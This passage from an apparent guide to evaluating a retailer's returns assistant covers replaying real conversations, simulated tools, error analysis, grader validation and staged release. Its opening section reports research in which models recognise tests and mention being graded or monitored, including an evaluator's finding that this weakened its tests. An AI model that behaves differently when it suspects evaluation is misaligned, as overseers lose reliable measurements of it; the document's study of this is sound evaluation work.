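Replayed conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this by showing GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asking whether each was a test or real use. It classified 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six groups of conventional tests. The conventional tests were usually recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the live conversations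 that GPT-5.2 classified as tests came from people doing homework or informally trying out the model, so some users' spot checks are recognisable too.

The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for passages about how somebody might grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12% of live conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, but in 0.84% to 76% of the conventional tests.

The contrast is not fully general. OpenAI notes in its public summary that many of its conventional tests also use real conversations and don't have this problem. Also, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations in the replay condition, whereas a release candidate has to continue conversations that another model began.

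Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), researchers at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, tested that harder situation in *EvalDetectBench*. They took conversations that six different models had written, had other models rewrite the last few messages, and asked whether the result was a test. Conversations begun by Claude models seemed more like real use than those begun by GPT or Gemini models, even after a model had rewritten the last nine messages. If the shop switches to another company's model, every replayed conversation will still contain the old model's style, which may affect how realistic the conversation seems. The study didn't measure whether this changes the model's behaviour.

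Li and colleagues also found that the share of transcripts a model classifies as tests depends heavily on what it is asked. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but over 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. OpenAI's live and replayed figures came from the same question, so the close match between them is more informative than the 5% itself.

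Even if models suspect a test about as often in replay as in live use, that doesn't prove the conditions are equally realistic. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant wrote that models often suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. The participant suggested that this also happens in live use, but less in replay without simulated tools. If so, models suspect a test slightly less often in replay because it leaves out some of these triggers.

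The problem may be growing. The newsletter Transformer reports that mentions of being evaluated are much more common from GPT-6 Astra than from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this weakened its tests of Astra.

### Tools that must not run twice

An assistant that acts through tools is harder to replay. If the new version could use the shop's real refund tool, replaying last month's conversations would pay out last month's refunds again. A team could cut off the tools, but then the new version would respond to errors caused by the test rather than by customers.

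OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the imitating model the original session, so that a repeated request could receive the same result, and a copy of the code from that time. The model could also search a database of past tool results and had read-only access to network services.

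A judge model then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The simulated session fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved both the simulation and the judge over eight rounds, so a judge built by someone else might still detect differences.

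They also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and found rates of misbehaviour close to the live ones. This is evidence that the tools were realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast because the old and new models were the same. OpenAI has continued to use this kind of simulation. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often mentions being tested, so rates from live use would make the comparison more convincing.

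The shop's tools are much simpler than a programmer's computer. For lookups, the team can return the result stored in the trace. For refunds and labels, it can return a made-up confirmation in the right format and record what the assistant tried to do. Nubank does something similar in its tests with simulated users. Alcobaça and colleagues report that most of the engineering effort went into connecting the pieces, and that the made-up replies need regular updates as the real tools change. Nubank's tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to read tool calls, but made-up replies can't show whether the payment system behind the tool works.

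The test has to give the assistant the date and order record as they stood when the customer wrote. Otherwise, if the team replays a June conversation in August, a jacket delivered 20 days before the customer wrote will appear to have arrived more than two months ago. The new version will correctly refuse the return, and a grader that checks for a return label will record a failure.

### Public conversations as a substitute

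Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT conversations because OpenAI keeps them private. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users explicitly agreed that their conversations could be published without their names.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last answer in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. An auditor with no better data could use them, but they are too weak to decide between models with similar failure rates.

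Sheahan and Carroll (2026) show in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that public chat data fails as a substitute for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. Errors for six such kinds of misbehaviour were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

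Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in an evaluation from Anthropic, the two rankings were almost identical. They concede that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same order, but it was OpenAI's o3, which could have the same bias.

WildChat is of little use to the returns team because hardly any of its conversations are about returning a purchase. Past chats between customers and the shop's human staff would be a better substitute before launch.

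### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a test that compares replay forecasts with live failure rates. Such a test needs private conversations from before and after a release, which few independent researchers can get. The closest outside work examines how realistic replays are, not how well they predict failure rates. Li and colleagues measured whether replayed conversations still look like real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes re-creating 50 real coding sessions from their first message and having a model compare each copy with the original.

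OpenAI chose the categories, supplied the conversations and built the graders, so outsiders can't check most of the numbers. The paper does report a failed prediction, a 21-fold error and corrections that weaken its case, which a company seeking only good publicity would probably have left out. The evidence comes from one company's general chatbot, and forecasts for a small application with different users might be better or worse.

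### What a small team can copy

The returns team could use a small sample, such as 2,000 customer messages from the past month, and have both the old and the new version answer each one. Running the old version again costs little.

Replaying the old version as well lets the team check before release whether the replay is realistic. If the old version announces refunds too early in 3% of its live answers but only 1% of its replayed ones, the replay is unrealistic, and the team should fix it before trusting any forecast based on it.

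The old version's answers also make the comparison fairer, because both versions face the same messages under the same conditions. Suppose both versions announce a refund too early on 20 messages, only the old version does on another 40, and only the new version does on another 15. The rate falls from 3% to 1.75%. If the versions were equally good, the 55 messages on which they differ would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries. Somebody should read those 55 pairs of answers, starting with the 15 new failures. The team also needs to check its grader against human judgement, because some of the failures it counts may be the grader's mistakes.

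Before release, the team should write down its forecasts next to the current live rates. If the forecasts prove no more accurate than assuming the rates won't change, the team can still use replay to find new faults, but it should stop quoting the forecasts.

Customers' privacy limits which conversations a team can use. OpenAI took conversations only from users who allow it to use their data to improve models, and had software remove names and other identifying details first. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore describe the remaining users best, and people who opt out may well discuss more sensitive matters. If the shop left out conversations with attachments, its test would miss many customers who send a photo of a broken zip.

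The shop should make sure that customers have agreed to this use of their messages and that the agreement covers whoever will receive them. Replaying conversations through another company's model sends that company the customers' words, even if the shop later decides against the model. The shop can replace names and addresses, using the same replacements in a conversation and its order records so that the assistant can still match the two.

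### What replay misses

Replay stops after one answer. If the new version asks the customer with the scarf for her aunt's email address, she isn't there to say she doesn't know it or to close the window in annoyance. In early experiments, OpenAI continued the conversations with simulated users and found no meaningful improvement in its forecasts. But its graders grade only one answer at a time, so they could miss a returns assistant that gives five reasonable answers and never produces a return label. To learn how customers react, the team needs a staged release.

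The earlier part of each conversation also reflects the old version's behaviour. If a new version flatters users a little in every answer, it would build on its own flattery in live use. In replay, it always starts from a conversation in which the old version flattered less. This might help explain why the forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, although OpenAI attributes most of its largest errors to test conditions.

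Old conversations can't show how people will use a new feature. If a shop lets its assistant arrange exchanges for the first time, last month's customers will hardly have mentioned them, or will have given up when the old version said it couldn't help. The team has to write test cases for the feature, as it did before the first launch.

Replay is also likely to miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the dangerous conversations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. OpenAI has also announced LASER, a method that uses classifiers and reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating.

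The shop reaches this limit much sooner. If the assistant reveals another customer's address in one answer out of 10,000, a replay of 2,000 messages has only an 18% chance of showing the fault. Red teaming is a far better way to look for it.

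## Reading live conversations and sorting the failures

Replay forecasts need a list of failure types, and the returns team has only a few from its test cases and red teaming. To find the rest, someone has to read customers' conversations with the assistant and sort the problems into types, a process practitioners call error analysis.

*AI Evals* describes it as the most important activity in evaluation. The procedure is:

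1. Draw a varied sample of traces.
2. Have someone who knows the customers read them and write free notes on whatever went wrong.
3. Group the notes into failure types and count the traces in each.
4. Continue until new traces stop revealing failure types or changing the existing ones.

Error analysis and spot checks both rely on a person reading and judging answers. But in error analysis, customers wrote the messages, so the inputs aren't limited to what three colleagues could think of. The team plans the sample before it sees any answers. It also stores each note with its trace, so a colleague can dispute the judgement or rerun the case after a repair.

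Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 30 traces without help from a model and about 100 in all. Both numbers come from their experience with clients and students, not from an experiment. By the rule of three, 30 random conversations will very probably include a given fault that affects 10% of traffic, and 100 will very probably include one that affects 3%.

### Choosing the conversations

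If the assistant fails in 4.8% of conversations, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five failures, so practitioners look for a varied sample. The team can use software to group conversations by content and take a few from each group, or pick out extreme ones, such as those with very many messages or tool calls. It can also read conversations that a grader has flagged or customers have complained about.

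Each shortcut misses some failures. A grader mostly finds the kind of failure it was built to find, and a customer who believes a false message about her refund won't complain that day. *AI Evals* therefore advises including some random traces in every batch. The returns team could read 100 random traces and 50 picked for variety. They should keep the two sets separate, because only the random traces can show how common a problem is.

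### Writing the notes

The head of support is the obvious person to read the conversations, since she knows what customers expect and what her staff would have done. *AI Evals* recommends giving one such expert the final say on quality, at least in small and medium-sized companies. She will need a colleague who reads Spanish for the Spanish conversations, because a translation can lose the tone of a reply.

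She writes down anything that made the assistant less useful, even if the model wasn't at fault. For example, she notes when the assistant confirms that a replacement has been sent but can't provide a tracking link. She leaves the cause for later so that she can read more conversations and describe the problems better. At first she notes only the earliest failure in each trace, because later ones often follow from it. An assistant that opens the wrong order may then quote the wrong price and refuse the return, but only the first mistake needs fixing.

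The order record should appear beside the conversation on her screen. She can then see whether a return label exists without interpreting the tool calls.

Husain and Shankar want a reviewer to read the first 30 traces without a model's help, because its suggestions could influence what the reviewer notices. A model can then search the remaining traces for similar problems, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

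### Five notes from the returns assistant

Suppose her notes include these:

1. "Says refund is on its way. Refund tool had returned an error."
2. "Promises a label by email. No label in the order record."
3. "Refuses a valid return. Counted 30 days from dispatch, not delivery."
4. "Husband died, day 34, gets the standard refusal. I'd have passed her to one of us."
5. "Creates a label for the jacket, never mentions the shoes."

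Sorting the notes by subject isn't much use to a developer. It puts the first under refunds, the second under labels, and the third and fourth under refusals. But the first two describe the same fault, a claim that something has happened when it hasn't. The two refusals have little in common, since one breaks the shop's policy and the other follows it too rigidly. Language models can propose groupings, but they tend to make this kind of mistake. *AI Evals* gives the example of a model that groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, though they need different fixes.

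A better sorting gives four failure types:

| Failure type | Notes | A conversation fails if | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims an action that hasn't happened | 1, 2 | The assistant says a refund or label is done or on its way, and the order record shows none | Model finds the claim, code checks the record |
| Miscounts the return period | 3 | The assistant refuses a return as too late within 30 days of delivery | Model finds the refusal, code compares the dates |
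| Keeps a case that needs a colleague | 4 | The customer mentions a death or serious illness, and the assistant refuses without offering a human colleague | Model |
| Drops part of a request | 5 | The customer asks for several things, and the assistant never deals with one of them | Model |

The definitions will need more work. For example, the head of support has to decide whether a conversation fails if the customer closes the window before the assistant gets to the shoes, and write the answer into the definition. Otherwise, two people will count the same conversation differently.

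She then counts the traces in each type and sets priorities by both the count and the damage each type does. One conversation in which a stranger learns a customer's address matters more than 20 replies that are too long.

### How reviewers' standards change

The head of support may judge the hundredth trace by different criteria than the first. *AI Evals* warns about this problem, which is called criteria drift. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named it in *Who Validates the Validators?* after noticing it while testing EvalGen. This tool suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs, writes several possible graders for each criterion, and keeps the graders that best match the user's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

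Nine practitioners who had built on language models each tried the tool for up to 40 minutes. They were given 100 tweets. From each tweet, GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted up to three well-known people or things and written a sentence about each. The participants had to produce a set of graders for this task. They were allowed to change the task, and one of them changed it.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had a rule that everything the model extracted should be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output that broke it. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to marking outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another participant couldn't decide whether the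 model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike, and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

Adding a criterion usually means the reviewer has learned something, but relaxing one is harder to interpret. The proper-noun rule may have been too strict, or the two participants may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. The study doesn't show which happened, because nobody had established the right grades in advance. If the head of support stops marking long replies as failures after the sixtieth one, she should check whether customers still mind them.

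Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled with more time, and compare them to legal standards, which courts keep refining as new cases arrive. That is plausible, but a 40-minute session is too short to test it. The participants had also volunteered in response to a post about this problem, and they were developers judging somebody else's task. A person who has handled returns for ten years may have firmer standards. Shankar also co-wrote *AI Evals*, so the guide's warnings about drift are not independent support for the study.

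Later work suggests that reading outputs can also lead people to neglect useful criteria. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), subject experts used their knowledge to set detailed criteria before they saw any outputs. After reading some, experts and ordinary users added new criteria but paid less attention to certain earlier ones, possibly because the outputs had narrowed their focus. That is another reason for the head of support to write down the shop's fixed rules before she starts reading.

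Practice does not guarantee better judgement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated a chatbot's answers over several rounds. In the first two rounds, they grew more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they sometimes valued length and apparent effort above factual correctness.

The simplest remedy is to regrade earlier traces whenever a definition changes. Detecting slower drift requires a control. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated research ideas in two waves, with one control idea in both. The researchers treated any change in a person's rating of that idea as a shift in standards and subtracted it from that person's later ratings. The shop could do something similar by mixing the same 20 old traces, unmarked, into each month's reading. If the head of support fails six of them in June and nine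 in July, she has become stricter, which accounts for some of July's apparent rise in failures.

### When to stop reading

"Until new traces add nothing" is a vague instruction. A statistical estimate can make it more precise. According to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014), Alan Turing and Irving J. Good first developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. If the reader has gone through $n$ random traces, and $n_1$ failure types have appeared exactly once, then

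$$P(\text{next trace shows a new type}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

If eight failure types each appeared once in the 100 random traces, and the reader recorded at most one type per trace, the next trace has about an 8% chance of showing a new type.

To see why, you can compare each trace's failure type with those of the other 99. Eight of the 100 traces have a type that appears in no other trace. Each of those eight would have been new to someone who had read all the others, so the next trace should show a new type about 8% of the time. Traces without a failure count together as one familiar type.

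At 8%, the head of support can expect to read about 12 more traces to find another new type, and about 4,000 of the shop's 50,000 monthly conversations contain a problem that isn't on her list. This is more than the 2,400 failed conversations in the earlier calculation because her notes also cover minor annoyances, such as a missing tracking link. She should probably continue. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) gives a rule for this decision, which is to stop when the expected value of what the next observation would reveal is less than the time or money it takes. The paper also covers observations with several features each, which applies if she records every separate failure in a trace. The estimate is then the expected number of new types in the next trace, not a probability.

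The estimate is rough. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, cite a proof that its mean squared error is at most $1/n$. That allows a typical error of up to 10 percentage points for 100 traces and up to 5 for 400. These are worst cases, but an estimate of 8% could still be noticeably wrong. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which adapts the method to decide when to stop repeating a computer search, warns that a rule based on the estimate alone may stop too early in a small sample. If no type has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, but the team should still read another random batch before believing it.

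The calculation also requires independent random draws, so it can't include the 50 traces picked for variety. Those traces contain more oddities than ordinary traffic and would probably make the estimate too high. Predicting far ahead is riskier still, because according to Chatterjee and colleagues, the usual formula for the number of new types in a second sample becomes unstable when that sample is as large as the first.

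The result also depends on how finely the reader sorts the failures. If she files every problem under "unhelpful answer", she will never see a new type. Even if the estimate is low, the missing types may be serious.

Reviewers stop reading traces only temporarily, since a new model or feature can bring new failures. *AI Evals* suggests reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks.

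### From a failure type to a repair

A count of failures doesn't tell the team what to change. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 had trouble turning their results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap". One team accepted a tester's view that its chatbot was patronising but didn't know whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. At another company, a practitioner asked whether the team would withdraw the product if its answers scored badly on how well they were grounded in the retrieved documents, and nobody replied.

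A narrow failure type such as "claims an action that hasn't happened" is more useful to a developer than a score of 4.6 out of ten, but it can still have several causes. The refund tool may send an unclear reply, the instructions may not tell the model to wait for confirmation, or the model may ignore its instructions.

The trace is the place to start. *AI Evals* suggests counting failures in a table, with rows for the last step that worked and columns for the first step that failed. In its example, 12 failures occurred between writing a database query and running it, and only two occurred at another point, so a developer knows where to look first. The single-message test described earlier will then show whether the failure depends on the rest of the conversation.

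Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and logging the date, the effect and whether the team kept the change. Suppose the returns team has saved 12 conversations in which the assistant announced a refund too early. It runs each one five times, and the fault appears in 31 of 60 runs. The refund tool replies "request received", which the model may be treating as success. After a developer changes this reply to "refund not yet issued", the fault appears in four of 60 runs. When the developer also adds an instruction to wait for confirmation, the fault appears in five, so the team removes the instruction and keeps the new reply.

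This method can miss faults that arise only when several changes combine, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic update, so the team should also test the final combination. Van der Maden and colleagues also recommend deciding during design how the team would detect each likely failure and what it could adjust, and keeping a shared record of what it learns. They drew these recommendations from the accounts of successful teams and from related work, and did not test whether following them closes the gap.

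### Building a grader

Many types of failure never need a grader, because the team can fix them immediately. Husain and Shankar reserve language-model graders for failures that persist after the obvious fixes and that code can't detect. These graders take a lot of work to build and need regular maintenance.

To check for a failure such as "keeps a case that needs a colleague", the grader receives the failure's definition, a few examples and the relevant part of a trace, and answers pass or fail. *AI Evals* recommends this over a score from one to five because people disagree about the difference between a three and a four and tend to choose the middle when unsure. It also recommends using a separate grader for each failure type and leaving out parts of the trace that might distract the model.

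The head of support first labels 100 to 200 conversations for this one failure type, including plenty of both passes and failures. If the failure occurs in 1% of conversations, she would need to read about 5,000 random ones to find 50 failures. The team can instead search for words such as "died" or "hospital", but this finds the obvious cases, and the grader may do worse on a customer who writes only that "he won't be needing it now". The team should therefore also add any failures from the random sample to the labelled set.

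Next, the team divides the labels. With 200 conversations, and following the proportions in *AI Evals*, it could use:

- 30 as a source of examples for the grader's instructions;
- 85 for comparing the grader's answers with hers and improving the instructions;
- 85 for a single test at the end.

The last group has to stay unused until then, like the test cases hidden from the developers before launch, because each rewording fits the grader more closely to the second group.

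Suppose the final 85 conversations contain 40 failures and 45 passes. The grader catches 36 of the failures (90%) and correctly passes 42 of the good conversations (93%). The team should report both rates and note that, with only 40 failures, the true catch rate could be from about 76% to 97%. The team will also need both rates to correct the failure rate it measures in live traffic.

A useless grader can still have a high agreement figure. If 1% of conversations contain the fault, a grader that passes everything will agree with the expert 99% of the time. In Shankar and colleagues' tests on summaries of medical calls, EvalGen's graders caught a third of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. That is about 72% agreement, only slightly better than the 68% they would have achieved by passing every summary. On product descriptions, the graders caught 73% of the bad outputs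 but wrongly failed 39% of the good ones.

When the grader and the expert disagree, the grader may not have been given a fact such as the delivery date, the definition may be vague, or the expert may have made a mistake. Clearer definitions often help. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that none of the models it tested was acceptably consistent on every criterion, but more detailed instructions tended to make their verdicts more consistent.

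To find out whether the definition is clear enough for people, a colleague can label some of the same conversations independently. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of conversations on which the two labelers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each marks 10% of the conversations as failures, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. Agreement of 94% would then give a kappa of only 0.67, a much weaker result than 94% suggests. The labelers should discuss the cases on which they differ, revise the definition and relabel the conversations it affects.

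A second language model cannot replace the colleague. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models grading one another can come to agree while drifting from human judgement, for example by scoring fluent answers above accurate ones.

Graders can also change after they have passed their test. *Who Drifted* (2026) regraded about 1,500 answers and 1,500 summaries with a newer version of the grading model, which was more lenient on every criterion. Giving the original model a stricter prompt instead lowered nearly all the scores. If the shop's supplier updates the grading model without notice, the assistant's failure rate may suddenly appear to drop. The team should keep the same model version where it can, and rerun the grader on conversations with trusted labels whenever the model or its instructions change.

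## Measuring failures in live traffic and acting on them

Now that the returns team has defined its failure types and checked its graders, it can start counting failures in live conversations. The count matters most just after a change, when nobody knows how well the new version will work for customers.

### Staged release

The team should randomly choose which customers get the new version first. Employees and volunteers are easier to recruit, but they will probably cope with faults that would defeat other customers. The software should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, so that someone who comes back the next day gets the same one. Everyone else stays on the old version, and the team compares the two groups over the same days. If it compared the new version with last month's figures, the effects of a postal strike this month could look like a fault in the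 assistant.

The right size for the first share of traffic depends on the failure the team wants to detect. Suppose the old version announces refunds too early in 1% of conversations, and the team wants to notice if the new one does so in 2%. With 5% of traffic, the new version handles about 583 conversations in a week, so the team should expect about six of these failures if the rate is unchanged and about 12 if it has doubled. If the team halts the rollout at 12 failures, it would stop a version with an unchanged rate only about 2% of the time, but it would catch a doubled rate only half the time. With 20% of traffic for a week, the expected numbers are 23 and 47. Halting at 34 gives about the same risk of a false alarm and catches the doubled rate about 98% of the time.

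The team can check such a count after every conversation without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the count never goes down. Comparing failure rates every day does raise that risk, since each new comparison could show an alarming difference by chance.

A sensible plan might start the new version at 1% of traffic, then move to 5% and 20%. At 1%, it handles about 17 conversations a day, roughly the size of a spot check, and the head of support can read them all. Each stage also has to last long enough for harm to show. If refunds normally take five working days, a customer whose refund was never sent won't ask about it until the following week.

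During each stage, the team would track tool errors, response times, every failure type that has a grader, and the share of return requests that end with a label or a correct refusal. It should write down the limits before the release, before anyone is tempted to explain away a bad number. If there is one confirmed case of a customer seeing someone else's address, the team should roll back immediately. If a count reaches its limit, or a reader feels that the new version is slightly off, the team should stop widening the release while somebody reads the traces. A reader's feeling is included because of what happened when OpenAI set one aside.

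A rollback has to restore the model, instructions, help pages and tool code together, because the old instructions may not work with the new tools. The team should rehearse it. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Rolling back doesn't recover money the assistant has already paid out or inform customers it has misled, so a colleague could approve every refund in the first stage.

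### What live signals miss

Customers' behaviour provides cheaper signals than graders do, and each has its own blind spot.

| Signal | Failures it misses | Harmless events it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down ratings | Any failure the customer doesn't notice, and most of those she does | Correct refusals that annoy her |
| Rephrased questions | Wrong answers she believes | A detail she had forgotten to mention |
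| Abandoned conversations | Wrong answers she reads to the end | Customers who got what they needed and left |
| Requests for a person | Customers who give up, or can't find out how to ask | Customers who always prefer a person |
| Complaints | Small losses, and anything from the past few days | Anger at the policy or the courier |

Suppose the assistant miscounts the days and tells a customer that she is too late to return a coat. If she believes it, she may thank the assistant and close the chat without producing any of the five signals. The order record still shows that she was within the return period.

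The signals can also improve while the service gets worse. Nubank counted sessions resolved without a request for human help, a reasonable measure for a bank that wants to relieve its staff. But the returns team could raise the same measure by making the button for reaching a colleague harder to find. The team should therefore also check an outcome in the order records, such as whether customers who asked to return something within the limit received a label.

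### A clinical system in live use

Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied how much a team can learn from ratings alone. An academic medical centre had built a language-model assistant into its electronic health records. Staff could ask it, for example, to summarise a patient's history, and could rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Between September 2025 and April 2026 the researchers collected 74,729 interactions, but only 1,196 (1.6%) had a rating, and 878 of those remained after the researchers removed follow-up questions, incomplete records and the hospital's own red-teaming.

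The researchers wanted to predict, before the assistant answered, whether the user would give the answer a thumbs-down. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a list of features into a probability. They trained it on eight weeks of ratings and used the next four weeks to choose its features and settings. Then they tested it on 19 weeks of ratings, adding each week's ratings to the training data only after predicting them.

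The main result was an AUROC of 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767) for the chosen model. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen rejected query a higher risk score than a randomly chosen accepted one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model used the query's text, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models would answer. It scored 0.618 with the text alone and 0.715 with everything except the text, so adding the text to the other inputs improved prediction very little.

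In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained that a summary left out a pacemaker, earlier stents and the reason for the patient's admission. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expect more clinical detail and that a general summary may be enough for a nurse practitioner's work. That is plausible, but the nurse practitioners may also have missed errors that the physicians would have caught. Nobody checked the answers against the patients' records, so the study can be used to predict user dissatisfaction but not errors in the answers.

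The predictions were also only modestly accurate. When the researchers set a threshold to turn the scores into yes-or-no predictions, 65.1% were right, compared with 60.7% for always predicting acceptance. GPT-4.1 was right 55.3% of the time when given the same information and asked for its own prediction.

Ratings this sparse can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Users rejected a third of the 878 rated answers. If dissatisfied users were ten times as likely as satisfied ones to rate an answer, only 4.8% of all answers would have displeased their users, but if satisfied users were twice as likely to rate, half would have. The study's data can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities. Registered nurses did rate answers far more readily than residents (doctors in training), who used the system often but seldom rated it.

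### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can label every conversation, which removes the problem of who chooses to respond, but it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity $c$ is the share of good conversations it passes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the grader flags this share of conversations, by the same reasoning as for the judge of red-team attacks:

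$$q = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction for medical screening tests. Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 9% of the shop's 50,000 conversations in a month, or 4,500. The estimated failure rate is $(0.09 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 - 1)$, or 5.3%. About 2,130 of the flagged conversations are real failures and 2,370 are false alarms, and the grader has missed about 530 other failures.

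The estimate is very sensitive to the specificity. If the true specificity were 93%, the failure rate would be 2.7%, and if it were 97%, the rate would be 7.8%. At 90% the formula gives a negative number, which means that the measured specificity must be too low, or that it comes from conversations unlike the current traffic. If the team measured sensitivity on $n_f$ failed conversations and specificity on $n_g$ good ones, the approximate standard error for $N$ graded conversations is

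$$\frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{n_f} + \frac{(1-p)^2 c(1-c)}{n_g}}$$

With 100 labelled conversations of each kind, this comes to 2.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty in the specificity. Labelling 300 more failures would leave it at 2.8, while labelling 300 more good conversations would halve it to 1.4. The good conversations should be a random sample from traffic, because a grader that grades ordinary conversations correctly may misgrade ones chosen for their difficulty.

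This grader isn't useful for a rare fault, even with correction. If the true rate is 0.1%, the month contains 50 failures. The grader flags 40 of them along with about 2,500 good conversations, so someone would have to read about 63 flagged conversations to find each real failure. For a fault like this, the team needs a check with almost no false alarms, such as code that compares any address in a reply with the logged-in customer's address.

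### Reading more of the suspicious conversations

The team can also use the grader only to choose which conversations to read, and have people determine how many failed. Suppose the head of support reads a random sample of 200 from the 4,500 conversations the grader flagged and another 200 from the 45,500 it passed. She finds 95 failures in the first sample and two in the second.

Her raw failure rate, 97 out of 400, is 24%, because she read flagged conversations far more often than they occur. To correct this, she weights each conversation by the number it stands for, which is 4,500/200 = 22.5 for a flagged one and 45,500/200 = 227.5 for the rest:

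$$\frac{95 \times 22.5 + 2 \times 227.5}{50{,}000} \approx 5.2\%$$

The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. If she had drawn 400 conversations at random from all traffic, it would have been 1.1 points, and she would have found only about 21 failures to learn from instead of 97. This method doesn't require knowing the grader's sensitivity or specificity. A poor grader makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

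Each failure she finds among the unflagged conversations shifts the estimate by nearly half a percentage point, so she should spend more of her reading time on those if she wants a more precise rate. Reading more flagged conversations would give her more examples of failures to fix.

The same weighting works with other reasons to suspect a conversation, such as a complaint, unusual length or a risk score like the one in the clinical study. The software must record each conversation's probability of being selected, which must always be above zero. If the head of support read only flagged conversations, the estimate would leave out the 530 failures that the grader missed.

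### When the traffic changes

An audit of this size is too slow to reveal a sudden fault. A random sample of 100 conversations a week has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 7% could easily be chance. The share of conversations the grader flags is a poor estimate of the failure rate, but it is useful for detecting sudden changes because the grader checks every conversation. At about 11,700 conversations a week, chance alone moves a 9% share by only about 0.3 points, while a one-point rise in the true failure rate raises this grader's share by 0.75 points.

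When the failure rate jumps, the assistant may have got worse, customers may be asking different things, or the grader may have changed. The team can test the grader by having it regrade old conversations that have trusted labels. To separate the other two causes, the team can estimate the failure rate within each group of requests, then calculate the overall rate twice, once with the current mix of groups and once with the old mix.

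In the earlier example, the change in the mix of requests after Christmas alone raised the overall failure rate from 4.8% to 5.85%. Suppose the failure rate for incomplete requests also rises from 8% to 10%, which brings the overall rate to 6.55%. With the old mix, the overall rate would be 5.2%, so only 0.4 points of the 1.75-point rise would have occurred without that change. The team should fix whatever made incomplete requests fail more often, but most of the increase comes from having more of them, so a clearer form for returning presents might help more than a better model.

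### Grouping conversations without reading them

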